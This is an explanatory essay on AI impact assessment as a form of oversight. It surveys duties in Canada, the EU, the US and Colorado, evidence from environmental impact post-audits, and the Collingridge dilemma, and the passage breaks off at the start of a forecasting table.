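# Can impact assessment provide meaningful oversight of AI systems that change quickly?

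## What is an impact assessment of an AI system, and what is it meant to achieve?

An impact assessment of an AI system is a structured written study of how the system is likely to affect people and what safeguards its operator plans. It is meant to inform the decision about whether and how to use the system. A welfare office might write one before using software to pick out benefit claims for investigation, or a bank before using a model to score loan applicants. Canada and the United States require their federal departments and agencies to carry out such assessments. The European Union will require them from public bodies and some private companies from December 2027, and already requires the largest online platforms to carry out a related study. Colorado's legislature passed a requirement for private companies in 2024 but repealed it in 2026, before it took effect.

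Lawyers call an impact assessment an ex ante check, meaning it comes before a system goes into use. Ex post checks, such as lawsuits, inspections and accident investigations, come afterwards. The case for checking early is that some harms are hard to undo, and that an organisation which has signed a contract, trained its staff and switched off the old process has strong reasons to carry on whatever it learns. The worry is that assessors know least about the system's effects when they are freest to act, and that the system may change soon after they finish the assessment.

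An impact assessment involves the provider, which builds or sells the AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. They are sometimes the same organisation, but often a city or a bank buys a system from a software company. The provider then knows how the system was trained and tested, while the deployer knows whose cases it will process and what staff will do with the output. An assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, and most of the laws below require the deployer to write it.

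An impact assessment has to examine what will happen to people if a particular organisation uses a particular AI system for a particular purpose. This scope is broader than that of several similar documents, though an impact assessment can borrow from each of them. A technical evaluation measures how well a model does on set tasks. A conformity assessment checks a product, such as a lift or a toy, against legal requirements before sale. A data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law has required for risky uses of personal data since 2018, covers how that data is handled.

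### The usual steps

Most assessments go through roughly the same eight steps, though official forms word them differently. To illustrate the steps, suppose a city's welfare office wants to buy software that scores benefit claims for the risk of fraud, so that investigators can start with the highest-scoring claims.

The office first describes the system's purpose, who built the software, what data it uses, which decision the score feeds into, and what a caseworker does on seeing a high score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that Canadian federal departments must fill in, also includes questions on why the department wants to automate and whether the algorithm will keep learning once it is in use. This may be the most important step, because every later answer holds only for the system as the office described it.

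The assessors next identify the people affected. A stopped payment affects claimants, their children and their landlords, and the software also changes how caseworkers do their jobs. Some claimants will be more exposed than others. If the software learned from old investigations that concentrated on certain districts, people who live there may get higher scores for that reason alone.

The third step is to list possible harms. The office might list payments stopped in error, the debts that follow, exposure of private information, and unequal treatment of disabled people or migrants. Even software that works correctly can cause harm, since people who hear about it may stop claiming money the law entitles them to. The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025), which sets rules for US federal agencies, adds the effects of *not* using the AI. These matter because officials who review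 cases by hand also make errors.

Then the office rates each harm for likelihood and severity. Suppose it handles 200,000 claims a year and the software flags 5% of them, or 10,000. If 30% of the flagged claims turn out to be honest, 3,000 honest people come under suspicion. If the office suspends payment on every flagged claim for six weeks, those people lose a total of 18,000 weeks of payments each year, at least temporarily. An assessor could put those figures in the report. More commonly, an assessor rates likelihood as "possible" and severity as "moderate", for example, and reads the colour amber off a grid. The grid is quick and helps to rank twenty harms, but it is much less useful for checking a year later whether the assessor was right, because almost any outcome is compatible with "possible" and "moderate".

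The fifth step is to choose safeguards. The office could keep paying until a caseworker has looked at the file, offer a fast appeal, or drop a type of data that does more harm than good. It then rates the harms again on the assumption that the safeguards work. If caseworkers catch half the false alarms, 1,500 wrongful suspensions remain instead of 3,000. But "half" is also a forecast, since it depends on how busy caseworkers respond to what they see on the screen.

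After that, someone decides whether to go ahead, go ahead on conditions, change the design or drop the project. Memo 25-21 requires the official who accepts the risk to sign the assessment, so the decision can at least be traced to a named person. The office then publishes the assessment, in full or in summary, or sends it only to a regulator. The last step is review. A good assessment names its reassessment triggers, which are the dates, system changes or measured results that will oblige the office to assess again.

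Assessors have to revisit earlier steps as they complete later ones. Adding a safeguard changes the system, so its description must be updated, and a consultation in week six may identify a group of people nobody listed in week two.

### Where the idea came from

Nearly all impact assessment is modelled on an American environmental law, the National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. Before a federal agency takes a major action with significant effects on the environment, such as building a dam or a motorway, the Act requires it to write a detailed statement of those effects and of the alternatives to the project. Agencies circulate a draft, take comments and publish a final version, and opponents can go to court if they think the agency skipped something. But a court cannot reject a project under the Act for being a bad idea. The US Supreme Court held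 in 1989, in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, that the Act prescribes a procedure and no particular result, so an agency that has properly studied the damage a project would do may still go ahead with it.

The environmental statement is meant to work indirectly. The law requires officials to find out and publicly record what a project will do, but relies on embarrassment, politics and the officials' own consciences to influence their decisions. The newer duties for AI mostly rest on the same theory, so it matters a good deal whether it is correct.

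A second American experiment dealt with technology itself. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, a small agency under a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. Its staff informed legislators about the likely consequences of new technologies they might have to regulate, and wrote some 750 studies before Congress stopped funding the agency in 1995. Their subjects were closer to AI than a dam is, but the studies had less force than environmental statements because no particular project had to wait for one. Assessments of AI systems try to combine the two approaches by tying the study of a new technology to one organisation's decision to use it.

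Impact assessments were used for privacy, human rights and data protection before they were applied to algorithms. The most influential proposal for applying them to algorithms was *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), from the AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University. It was addressed to public agencies, few of which then had to disclose anything about the automated systems they were running. Most of what the public knew about these systems came from journalists, researchers and freedom-of-information requests.

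Their algorithmic impact assessment, or AIA, has five elements. The agency assesses its own existing and proposed systems for effects on fairness, justice and bias. It sets up a way for outside researchers to examine the systems over time. It gives public notice of the systems, the self-assessments and the plans for outside review before it acquires anything. It invites comments. The government gives affected people a way to challenge an inadequate assessment, or a harmful use that the agency has failed to correct.

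Reisman and colleagues wanted agencies to make all the disclosures, in a fixed order, before settling on a system, so that the public and elected officials could object before there was a contract. They also saw that a rule covering only purchases would miss systems acquired in other ways. They point to the New Orleans police, who got a data analysis platform from the company Palantir free of charge, which made the system less visible to the city council than a purchase would have been. When the arrangement became public, the mayor's office declined to renew it. In Seattle, the police obtained a surveillance drone through a federal grant. The proposal therefore covers any automated decision system, however the agency acquired it.

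Reisman and colleagues claimed four benefits for their proposal. The public would know which systems affect their lives, agencies would build up the expertise to judge what they buy, outside researchers would have a continuing chance to find problems, and people would have a real opportunity to dispute a system's use. They acknowledged that the precedent, environmental impact statements, had "by no means solved" environmental degradation, but cited others who credit the statements more modestly with making federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informing the public. They were less impressed by data protection assessments, which companies and agencies do not have to publish and which involve no review by outside researchers.

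Anyone comparing present law with the 2018 proposal will find the first element, self-assessment, almost everywhere. The other four are patchier.

### Four present duties

The table gives the outline of four duties that legislators and governments have since adopted.

| Duty | Who assesses | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The federal department that will use the system | At the start of design, again before launch, then on a schedule and after changes in function or scope | Anyone, on a government website |
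| EU: AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | A national regulator; for many public authorities, also the public, in summary |
| EU: Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 42 | Very large online platforms and search engines | Every year, and before launching a function likely to have a critical impact on the risks | The European Commission and a national regulator; later the public, with confidential parts removed |
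| US: Memorandum M-25-21 | The federal agency that will use the system | Before deployment, then periodically | A reviewer and a responsible official inside the agency; the White House budget office on request |

**Canada.** The Canadian duty dates from 2019 and is the oldest and most mechanical of the four. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system that makes, or helps an official make, an administrative decision about a client. The senior official in charge of the programme must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) and release the results before the system goes live.

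The May 2026 version of the AIA questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Of the six risk areas, data is worth the most, at 55 points, followed by impact on people's rights, health, finances and so on, at 52. The type of decision is worth only 8. The department adds up its risk points to get a raw score, and may take 15% off only if its mitigation answers earn at least 80% of the available points. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels, each covering a quarter of the scale. Level I (25% or less) means hardly any effect on people, and Level IV (above 75%) is for the gravest effects.

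The level determines what the department must do next, and one extra point for safeguards can remove another safeguard, the requirement that a human make the final decision. A system with 90 risk points, or 53%, is at Level III. If the department claims 61 of the 77 mitigation points, it misses the threshold for a deduction and the system stays at Level III. With 62 points, the deduction applies, the score drops to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the system moves to Level II. Under the 2024 text of the directive, a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, while the system may decide alone at Levels I and II. Level III also requires approval from the department's top civil servant, and Level IV from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee. Level II requires neither approval.

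Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is strict on mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but lenient on risk questions, because not knowing the answer counts as low risk.

Canada's process is more open than the other three. The department fills in the questionnaire at the start of design, when the answers can still influence the system, and again before launch, to check that the answers match what it built. It publishes the second version on the government's open data portal. From Level II upwards, the department must also have at least one qualified expert review the system (two at Level IV) and publish the review or a plain-language summary. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat acknowledges on the same page that risks are "difficult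 to fully anticipate during the development of a system", and gives that as the reason for regular reviews. It suggests more frequent reviews where a system affects many people or its environment changes fast, but each department sets its own interval.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). High-risk systems are those whose use the Act singles out for stricter duties, for example in education, hiring, policing or access to benefits. The requirement applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, such as education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice (Recital 96). It also applies to anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private company that uses high-risk software to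 sift job applications has other duties under the Act but does not have to write a FRIA. Operators of critical infrastructure are also exempt.

The full text, in the European Commission's *Article 27*, requires the deployer to describe six things: the process in which it will use the system; how long and how often it will use it; the groups of people likely to be affected; the specific risks of harm to them; the arrangements for human oversight; and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, by submitting a completed template.

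Unlike the eight steps above, Article 27 does not require the deployer to rate the likelihood of harm, consider alternatives to the system, or consult the people affected. The deployer must notify the authority but does not have to wait for its approval. In similar cases, the deployer may reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one by the provider. The deployer also decides whether something has changed enough to need an update.

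The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments nicknamed the Digital Omnibus on AI, reduced the work a little further. A deployer that has already written a data protection impact assessment may now refer to its relevant sections or copy them into the FRIA. The template that the Commission's AI Office must produce has to allow this. Reusing sections is sensible where the two assessments overlap, but it also makes it easier to treat the FRIA as a repeat of the privacy assessment, even though harms such as a wrongly refused loan are not mainly privacy harms.

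Public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database, and the entries that the European Commission lists for them include a summary of the FRIA's findings. Most of the database will be public, but entries on policing, migration and border control will not. Banks and insurers do not have to register, so their assessments go only to the regulator. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request documents through the market surveillance authority when their work requires it. The Act's schedule of fines covers the general duties of deployers but not Article 27, so for most deployers the penalty for skipping a FRIA will depend on what each member state enacts.

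The Digital Services Act, an EU law of 2022, requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks of their services. Article 34 includes algorithmic systems in this assessment, which makes it relevant to AI because these services use algorithms to choose what people see, remove posts and place advertisements. The law names four groups of risk: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, civic debate and public security; and gender-based violence and harm to public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

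The law accounts for change by requiring the company to assess the risks at least once a year, and before it deploys any function likely to have a critical impact on them. A new recommendation method or a built-in chatbot could qualify. The company makes the first judgement about what is "critical", but the Commission can disagree and open a case.

The DSA also has the strongest outside check of the four. An independent auditor examines the company's compliance every year, at the company's expense. Article 42 requires the company to send the results of its risk assessment to the Commission and the national regulator, and to publish them, without confidential information, within three months of receiving the audit report. Because publication comes after the audit, the public sees the results late. The first group of platforms had to complete their assessments in August 2023, but the public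 could not read them until November 2024, more than a year too late to object to a feature before launch.

US federal agencies must assess the impact of "high-impact" AI under Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued on 3 April 2025. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. The memorandum does not cover intelligence agencies or national security systems. Because it is an instruction within the executive branch, a later administration can withdraw it as easily as the current one withdrew the previous memorandum.

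An agency has to complete an assessment before it deploys such a system. The required contents are stricter than the EU's in some respects. They include the expected benefit, supported by metrics or analysis, the quality of the data, the potential effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the reviewer's comments go to the official who formally accepts the risk. If a high-impact system does not comply with the memorandum's minimum practices, the agency must stop using it. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they had put those practices in place.

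Small, time-limited pilots are exempt from these requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and must reconfirm the waiver each year. The Executive Office of the President requires agencies to publish summaries of these waivers and an annual inventory of their AI uses, but not the assessments themselves. The public can therefore learn that an agency waived an assessment more easily than they can learn what an assessment found.

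All four duties leave the first draft to an organisation that wants to use the system or already runs it. This is easy to defend because the organisation has the knowledge, but it also has an interest in the result. Each law also involves someone else: Canada requires an expert reviewer, the DSA an auditor, and the United States a colleague from elsewhere in the agency, while the AI Act requires the organisation to send its results to a regulator. None gives affected people a period before launch to challenge a poor assessment, which was the part of the AI Now proposal that would have given outsiders the most power. How far organisations comply with these duties is a separate question.

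### A postponement and a repeal

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for it and most other high-risk duties to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies were meant to use to show compliance weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

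The delay can be indefinite for systems already in use. Under the European Union's amended text, a high-risk system on the market or in service before the new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that starts using a credit-scoring model in November 2027 could run it for years without a FRIA, provided it does not significantly change the design. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

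Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required private deployers of high-risk systems to complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification, but Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) lists impact assessments among the requirements that the new statute eliminates, along with risk programmes and the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) describes the remaining rules as covering transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. Companies will have to tell consumers when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, and explain more when the decision goes against them. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced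 by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it. Colorado's 2021 privacy law still requires companies to assess some kinds of consumer profiling, but these assessments concern personal data, and companies give them to the state's attorney general only on request.

Colorado's legislators in effect replaced a study in advance with information and remedies after the fact. They may have been right to do so, depending on what the study would have achieved.

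### Three tests of meaningful oversight

An organisation can complete an impact assessment form without making the people it affects any safer. An assessment must pass three tests to count as meaningful oversight.

An impact assessment has to foresee the important harms. It can miss a trivial effect without failing, but it has failed if it devotes ten pages to data security and overlooks thousands of wrongly stopped payments. The best evidence of whether it foresaw the important harms comes from a post-audit, which compares the assessment's predictions with what happened. That is only possible if the predictions were definite enough to be wrong. A forecast that was accurate for the system at launch may not hold for the version that people encounter a year later.

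An impact assessment has to change decisions, for example by leading to a redesign, an added safeguard, a delay or a cancellation. A study that an office writes to justify a system it has already chosen fails this test, however accurate it is. It can be hard to tell whether an assessment changed a decision. A department that adds an appeal route during an assessment may have intended to add one anyway, and a department that drops a bad idea in the first week because it knows an assessment is coming may leave no record of having done so.

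An impact assessment also has to let outsiders hold the operator to account. This requires an accountability forum, a body that the operator has to answer to and that can impose consequences. It could be a regulator, a court, a legislature or an auditor with real powers. The forum needs to be able to see the assessment, question it, and act if the answers are bad. Publication alone only lets outsiders see the assessment and perhaps, to some extent, question it.

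An assessment can pass one test and fail the others. An accurate forecast may go unread, and a regulator with full powers may enforce an assessment whose forecast was wrong. An assessment that passes only the second test, leading a department to fix a flaw that nobody outside hears about, has still done some good. But it has worked as internal planning, and the people affected by the system have to take the department's word for it.

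## How accurate have impact predictions been where someone checked them?

Environmental assessment gives the best evidence on whether impact assessments foresee harms, because American agencies have been writing environmental statements since 1970 and a few researchers have later checked what happened. Dipper's *Monitoring and Post-auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment* (1998) reviewed the published checks, known as post-audits, and found that the practice was not widespread. One reason is that most projects do not pay for follow-up, as the planning consultant Ann Joyner explained in Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's Assessing the Assessments?* (2000). She said that consultants use formulas to decide how far a waste site should be from homes, but seldom return to find out whether the noise, dust and traffic affected residents as predicted.

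### Three national audits

Paul Culhane's American audit, published in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), began with a random sample of 150 impact statements that agencies filed between 1974 and 1978. His team then chose 29 for fieldwork, but not at random, because they wanted similar numbers of water, energy, highway, public-land and building projects, close enough together to keep travel costs down.

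The 29 statements contained 1,105 forecasts, counting any passage about a project's future consequences. Fewer than a quarter gave a figure for the outcome, and only one gave a numerical probability. The team picked 239 forecast impacts to check, using agency records and 120 interviews, and found adequate numerical data for only 53% of them. The team had planned to compare trends before and after each project statistically, but the forecasts and data were too poor, so they rated each case individually.

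They rated 65 outcomes as close to the forecast and another four as complicated but basically accurate, together a little under 30%. Another 64 fell within the range of a vague forecast. For example, the statement for a housing development in St Paul, Minnesota, said that the school system "has sufficient capacity to handle additional students". The local school had about 300 pupils and had once had almost 600, so the forecast would have been correct whether enrolment fell or almost doubled. In 35 cases the impact went in the predicted direction but was noticeably larger or smaller than forecast, and in 18 the statement predicted an effect that nobody could detect.

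Only 15 outcomes flatly contradicted the forecast. One involved a new housing estate in Virginia, next to a firing range used by police and prison officers. The statement said "there is no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983, a few dozen stray bullets fired by military police hit the estate's houses and yards.

In Australia, Ralf Buckley reviewed 181 environmental statements, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer. He tested only predictions that were quantified, critical to the project and checkable against monitoring data. In his results, published in 1991, the average accuracy of these predictions was 44%, with a standard error of five percentage points.

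The 44% figure is best read as a ratio between forecast and outcome, with the smaller number divided by the larger, not as the share of predictions that came true. If a factory is predicted to discharge 100 kilograms of zinc a day, the prediction scores 50% whether the factory discharges 200 kilograms or 50. A score of 44% therefore means a prediction was out by a factor of about 2.3, though a few of Buckley's cases were out by a factor of more than 100. Canadian Consulting Engineer commented that decision-makers would have done better to toss a coin, but this misreads the percentage, because a coin toss cannot estimate a discharge to within a factor of two or three.

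More worryingly, Buckley found that predictions were less accurate where the impact turned out worse than expected. Accuracy averaged 33% in those cases, an underestimate of roughly threefold, compared with 53% where the impact was as expected or milder. Together with the overall average, these figures imply that about 45% of the impacts were worse than predicted. Engineers size a filter or a settling pond to the predicted load, so a threefold underestimate can do far more damage than an overestimate of the same size.

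The British results look much better at first. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions from 28 projects, using site visits, interviews and documents. They could audit 488 of the predictions, and judged 383 accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate. They found only six impacts that no one had predicted.

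The 383 successes are 79% of the predictions that the team could audit, but 44% of all the predictions in the statements. (Buckley's 44% is unrelated, since it measures the size of errors.) The team could not audit 377 predictions, mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague or ambiguous, or the outcome depended on timing. The true success rate could be anywhere from 44%, if all of those predictions were wrong, to 88%, if all were correct. It would be generous to assume that they were as accurate as the rest.

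### Why the results look so different

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers treated vague forecasts. Culhane's data alone can produce all the different accuracy rates. Counting only the clear successes gives a rate of 29%. Dropping the 64 vague forecasts as uncheckable raises it to 39%, and counting them as correct because nothing contradicted them raises it to 56%.

Measured accuracy also depends on how accuracy is defined. Suppose an impact statement forecasts 100 lorries a day and 75 arrive. Buckley's method would score that at 75%, a British auditor might well call it "nearly accurate", and an American auditor could have classed it as "less than forecast". None of these is wrong, so figures such as "79% accurate" or "44% accurate" mean very little without the definition used.

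Researchers have disagreed about how much the vagueness matters. Peter Duinker, in the same Environment Canada volume, argued that it is better for a forecast to be quantitative and wrong than qualitative and untestable, because people learn by finding their mistakes. His example was a New Brunswick rule that made forestry companies preserve, at their own cost, most of the mature woodland where deer spend the winter. Nobody had forecast how many deer the rule would save, so no one could tell whether the deer benefited.

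Culhane disagreed. He wrote that Congress ordered thousands of environmental statements because it wanted agencies to think about consequences and expose their plans to outside review, not to give auditors tidy data. The school forecast was hard to audit, but it was a sensible thing to tell someone deciding whether to approve some flats.

Both views are partly right. The firing range forecast contained no measurements, yet one stray bullet was enough to refute it. A post-audit needs a prediction that some possible event would contradict, whether or not the prediction includes a number. Risk ratings like "possible" and "moderate" do not meet this condition. Their vagueness comes from how people write assessments rather than from what they assess, so there is no reason to expect AI assessments to be free of it.

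Impact statements are still often vague, ambiguous and unverifiable, according to EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand. It adds that reports tend to leave out how uncertain their predictions are, partly because the writers want to appear confident.

### Minor effects and serious ones

All three audits gave each prediction equal weight, so a correct forecast about dust during construction counted as much as a wrong one about poisoned groundwater. Morrison-Saunders (1996), in *EIA auditing to determine environmental management performance*, pointed out that an assessment could accurately predict a series of minor, reversible impacts, miss a major, permanent one, and still appear successful in an audit.

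Some evidence suggests that the more important forecasts are less accurate. Culhane grouped his ratings into a four-point scale, on which all 239 impacts averaged 2.80. The controversial impacts, which people had argued about before the project went ahead, averaged 2.29, and he rated none of them simply "close". Decision-makers presumably most needed these forecasts to be right.

Donald Hunsaker and Donald Lee, also writing for Environment Canada, compared assessments with events at four energy projects where accidents had happened. One was an underground oil store at West Hackberry, Louisiana. Its two environmental statements concentrated on spills during transport and expected any fire to be localised. In September 1978 oil escaped from a well during maintenance and caught fire. The fire burned for six days, killed one worker and seriously injured another. 72,000 barrels of oil escaped,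 much of it into a neighbouring lake and marsh. The assessors had considered the risk of fire but badly underestimated how large one could be.

The statement for the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania predicted radiation exposure more accurately. It estimated that a large loss of coolant would expose the surrounding population to a total of 1,100 person-rem, a unit that adds together everyone's radiation dose. After the 1979 accident, estimates of the actual dose ranged from 300 to 3,500 and averaged 1,900. But the statement's writers had considered such an accident very unlikely and had not imagined the sequence of valve failures and operator mistakes that caused it. Hunsaker and Lee's cases show that an assessment can list a hazard without taking it seriously. They cannot show how often assessments miss disasters, because Hunsaker and Lee selected projects that had had accidents.

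Most auditors begin with the predictions and look for matching impacts, which makes it easy to overlook an effect that nobody predicted. Morrison-Saunders also worked in the other direction, recording 75 actual impacts at six projects in Western Australia and tracing them back to the assessments. The assessors had predicted 57% of the impacts accurately and 29% inaccurately, and had not expected the remaining 14%. The British team may therefore have found only six unexpected impacts partly because it started from the predictions, although Morrison-Saunders's six projects are too few to be sure.

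Morrison-Saunders's study contains the best argument that assessments can be useful even when their predictions are wrong. Of the 75 impacts, 31 needed a response from the project's managers, and 28 got one. In 18 of those 28 cases, the assessors had predicted the impact inaccurately or not at all. At one new dam, the assessment predicted that migrating lampreys would get past the wall by travelling overland through the vegetation beside it, but they could not. When the managers saw this, they filled cracks and smoothed sharp corners on the wall, and put up mesh to guide the lampreys round. Later monitoring found that the changes worked. Morrison-Saunders thinks the assessment helped by making managers watch the lampreys.

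This is plausible, but he had no comparison group of projects without assessments, and good managers might have noticed the lampreys anyway. The example also depends on someone on site who could see the problem and had the authority to fix it.

He identified another problem with accuracy scores. About one in seven of the 340 predictions in his study described an impact that never occurred because managers had acted to prevent it. An auditor who only compares forecasts with outcomes will count these useful warnings as mistakes.

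### Promised benefits

Assessments also forecast benefits, and they tend to overstate them. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compared the forecasts for three coal mines in British Columbia with financial reports and other public documents. The mines delivered 59% of the forecast jobs and 34% of the forecast corporate tax revenue. Officials often approve such projects on the grounds that the economic benefits outweigh the environmental damage, which here included harm to the habitat of endangered caribou. The province's mining association called the information outdated, according to CTV News' *B.C. coal mines' economic impact overstated, thwarting environmental analysis*, although the audit covered the years up to 2019.

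In *Does regulation delay mines?* (2024), Collard, Dempsey and two colleagues looked at 27 approved mines, 13 of which had never operated. Among the mines with enough data, average output was 23% of the forecast and average employment 12%, counting unopened mines as zero. Without the unopened mines, output and employment were each about half of what the companies had forecast, but the employment figure comes from only four mines, one of which hired more people than forecast. Only one working mine had usable tax data, and it paid 7% of the predicted amount.

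A town that planned around 500 jobs is let down just as badly if the mine never opens, so unopened mines should count when judging whether towns could rely on the predictions. But an unopened mine also does less damage, so the lower averages that include these mines make the province's bargain look worse than it was.

In *Accountability and Transparency in British Columbia's Mining Sector*, Al Bouchi, Collard and Dempsey (2025) discussed these findings with 12 experts from industry, government, law and elsewhere. They report that no provincial agency has the job of comparing forecasts with results. Companies usually give a single figure for jobs or revenue. They ought to give a range, because metal and coal prices swing widely and are the most common reason for delay. A company that needs approval has an incentive to choose an optimistic figure if nobody will check it. A government department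 has the same incentive when it wants a new AI system and has to state the expected benefit in its own assessment.

### From mines to software

Environmental assessors make predictions under fairly good conditions. Engineers build a road once, on a surveyed site, with methods they have used for decades. The road then stays in place, and a mistaken noise forecast affects the people who live beside it.

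Software is easier to copy, alter and reuse. Forty welfare offices, each with different claimants and differently trained caseworkers, could adopt the fraud-scoring program from the earlier example. If the offices also copied one another's assessments, a single wrong assumption would affect claimants in all forty. The provider might change the program a month later, and an office might start using the scores to prioritise housing applications, a use nobody had assessed. Forecasting what an AI system will do adds further problems. Assessors of AI are unlikely to match the more accurate environmental predictions over a period of years, particularly for a system without close precedents.

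Physical projects change too, so their contrast with AI systems is one of degree. *Undermining environmental assessment laws* (2022) found that companies asked to amend their plans for 15 of the 23 mines approved in British Columbia between 2002 and 2020, and that 98% of their 49 requests succeeded. Those companies had to apply to make changes, while a software provider can often release an update overnight.

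A project can also stay as designed while its surroundings change. One of Culhane's 15 failures involved a Massachusetts harbour that the US Army Corps of Engineers deepened so that larger tankers could use it. At about the same time, the power station that received most of the large tankers closed. Arrivals of deep vessels fell from 30 to 50 a year to 15 to 25, and the main economic argument for the work no longer held.

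Software operators can check some forecasts quickly and cheaply. A welfare office that predicts that 30% of flagged claims will be honest can compare this with its caseworkers' findings after a few months, whereas biologists may need years to learn what a dam has done to a fish population. If forty offices already use the same system, the next one could also base its forecast on their records. Al Bouchi and colleagues likewise recommend using the results of similar existing mines, in addition to models, to predict what a new mine will deliver.

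But those records mostly cover what the office did, with much less about what happened to people afterwards. They will not show who gave up claiming, or who borrowed money at very high interest while waiting for a payment. Culhane's team likewise found numerical data most often for economic effects and least often for biological ones, and Culhane noted that agencies knew least about the physical and biological consequences the law was meant to reduce. A welfare office could similarly have precise figures for the staff hours it saved and almost none for the hardship it caused.

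## Why are the consequences of AI hard to foresee?

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave the best-known account of the difficulty of foreseeing a technology's consequences in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is young, people can still change its course but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling quote the second half of his argument in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

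Collingridge did not expect research to remove the first half of the problem. He wrote that "the future development of the technology cannot be foreseen in any detail" because it depends on too many unknown factors (quoted in Liebert and Schmidt, 2010, *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that a technology's effects become visible only after people build it into products, use it widely and arrange their economic and social lives around it.

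The second half of Collingridge's dilemma can apply to software, even though a provider can often replace a program overnight. Collingridge was worried about entrenchment, which happens when other things come to depend on a technology. For example, the welfare office from the earlier sections uses software to score benefit claims for fraud. After three years, it may have let half its investigators go, redesigned its forms around the software and started sending the scores to other departments. The office could still switch the software off quickly, but it would struggle to check claims without it.

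Liebert and Schmidt point out that Collingridge was vague about what counts as "early" and "late". This matters for AI because the same system can be at both stages at once. If the office's software runs on a general-purpose model with millions of other users, the office is too late to influence the model, but its own use of the model is new and it can still decide against it. It can also learn from the other users. A deployer is therefore in a better position than the dilemma suggests, at least if others have already used a similar system for a similar purpose. Collingridge himself thought people could act despite the dilemma, and he recommended choices that are easy to reverse.

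### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

An assessor faces a risk, in the strict sense, when she knows both the possible outcomes and their odds. If the welfare office has investigated several thousand flagged claims and found 30% of them honest, it can expect about 3,000 of the next 10,000 flagged claims to be honest, as long as neither the claims nor the software changes much.

An assessor faces uncertainty when she can list the possible outcomes but has no good basis for estimating how likely each one is. For example, a caseworker who sees a high fraud score might read the file more carefully, or might trust the score and skip the file. The assessor can easily imagine both, but she can't tell how often each will happen in a particular office, with its own caseworkers and backlog, until someone watches them work.

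Under ignorance, the assessor has not thought to list the outcome. Social media, where algorithms choose what people see, is a likely example. In *Predicting the traffic jam not the automobile*, Ball cites researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development who asked readers to imagine that behavioural scientists had predicted the effects of social media on mental health and democratic life before it existed. An assessor who examined an early social network for privacy and data security could have done a careful job without mentioning either effect.

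The first lesson in the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, drawn from a set of case studies, is to respond to ignorance as well as to uncertainty and risk. An office can prepare for surprises it cannot predict by setting up a complaints line that accepts any kind of complaint, or by asking people whose lives are unlike the assessors' to read the draft. Rating grids make ignorance harder to respond to because the reader cannot tell what a rating is based on. An assessor may write "possible" because she has measured a rate of 30%, because she can imagine the outcome but has no data, or because the form required an answer.

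### What will the models be able to do?

Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check than forecasts of its effects, because a benchmark, or standard test, produces a score on a known date. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people answered forecasting questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in one of these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events, mainly geopolitical ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the 38 of 172 questions that could be scored by 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

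| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
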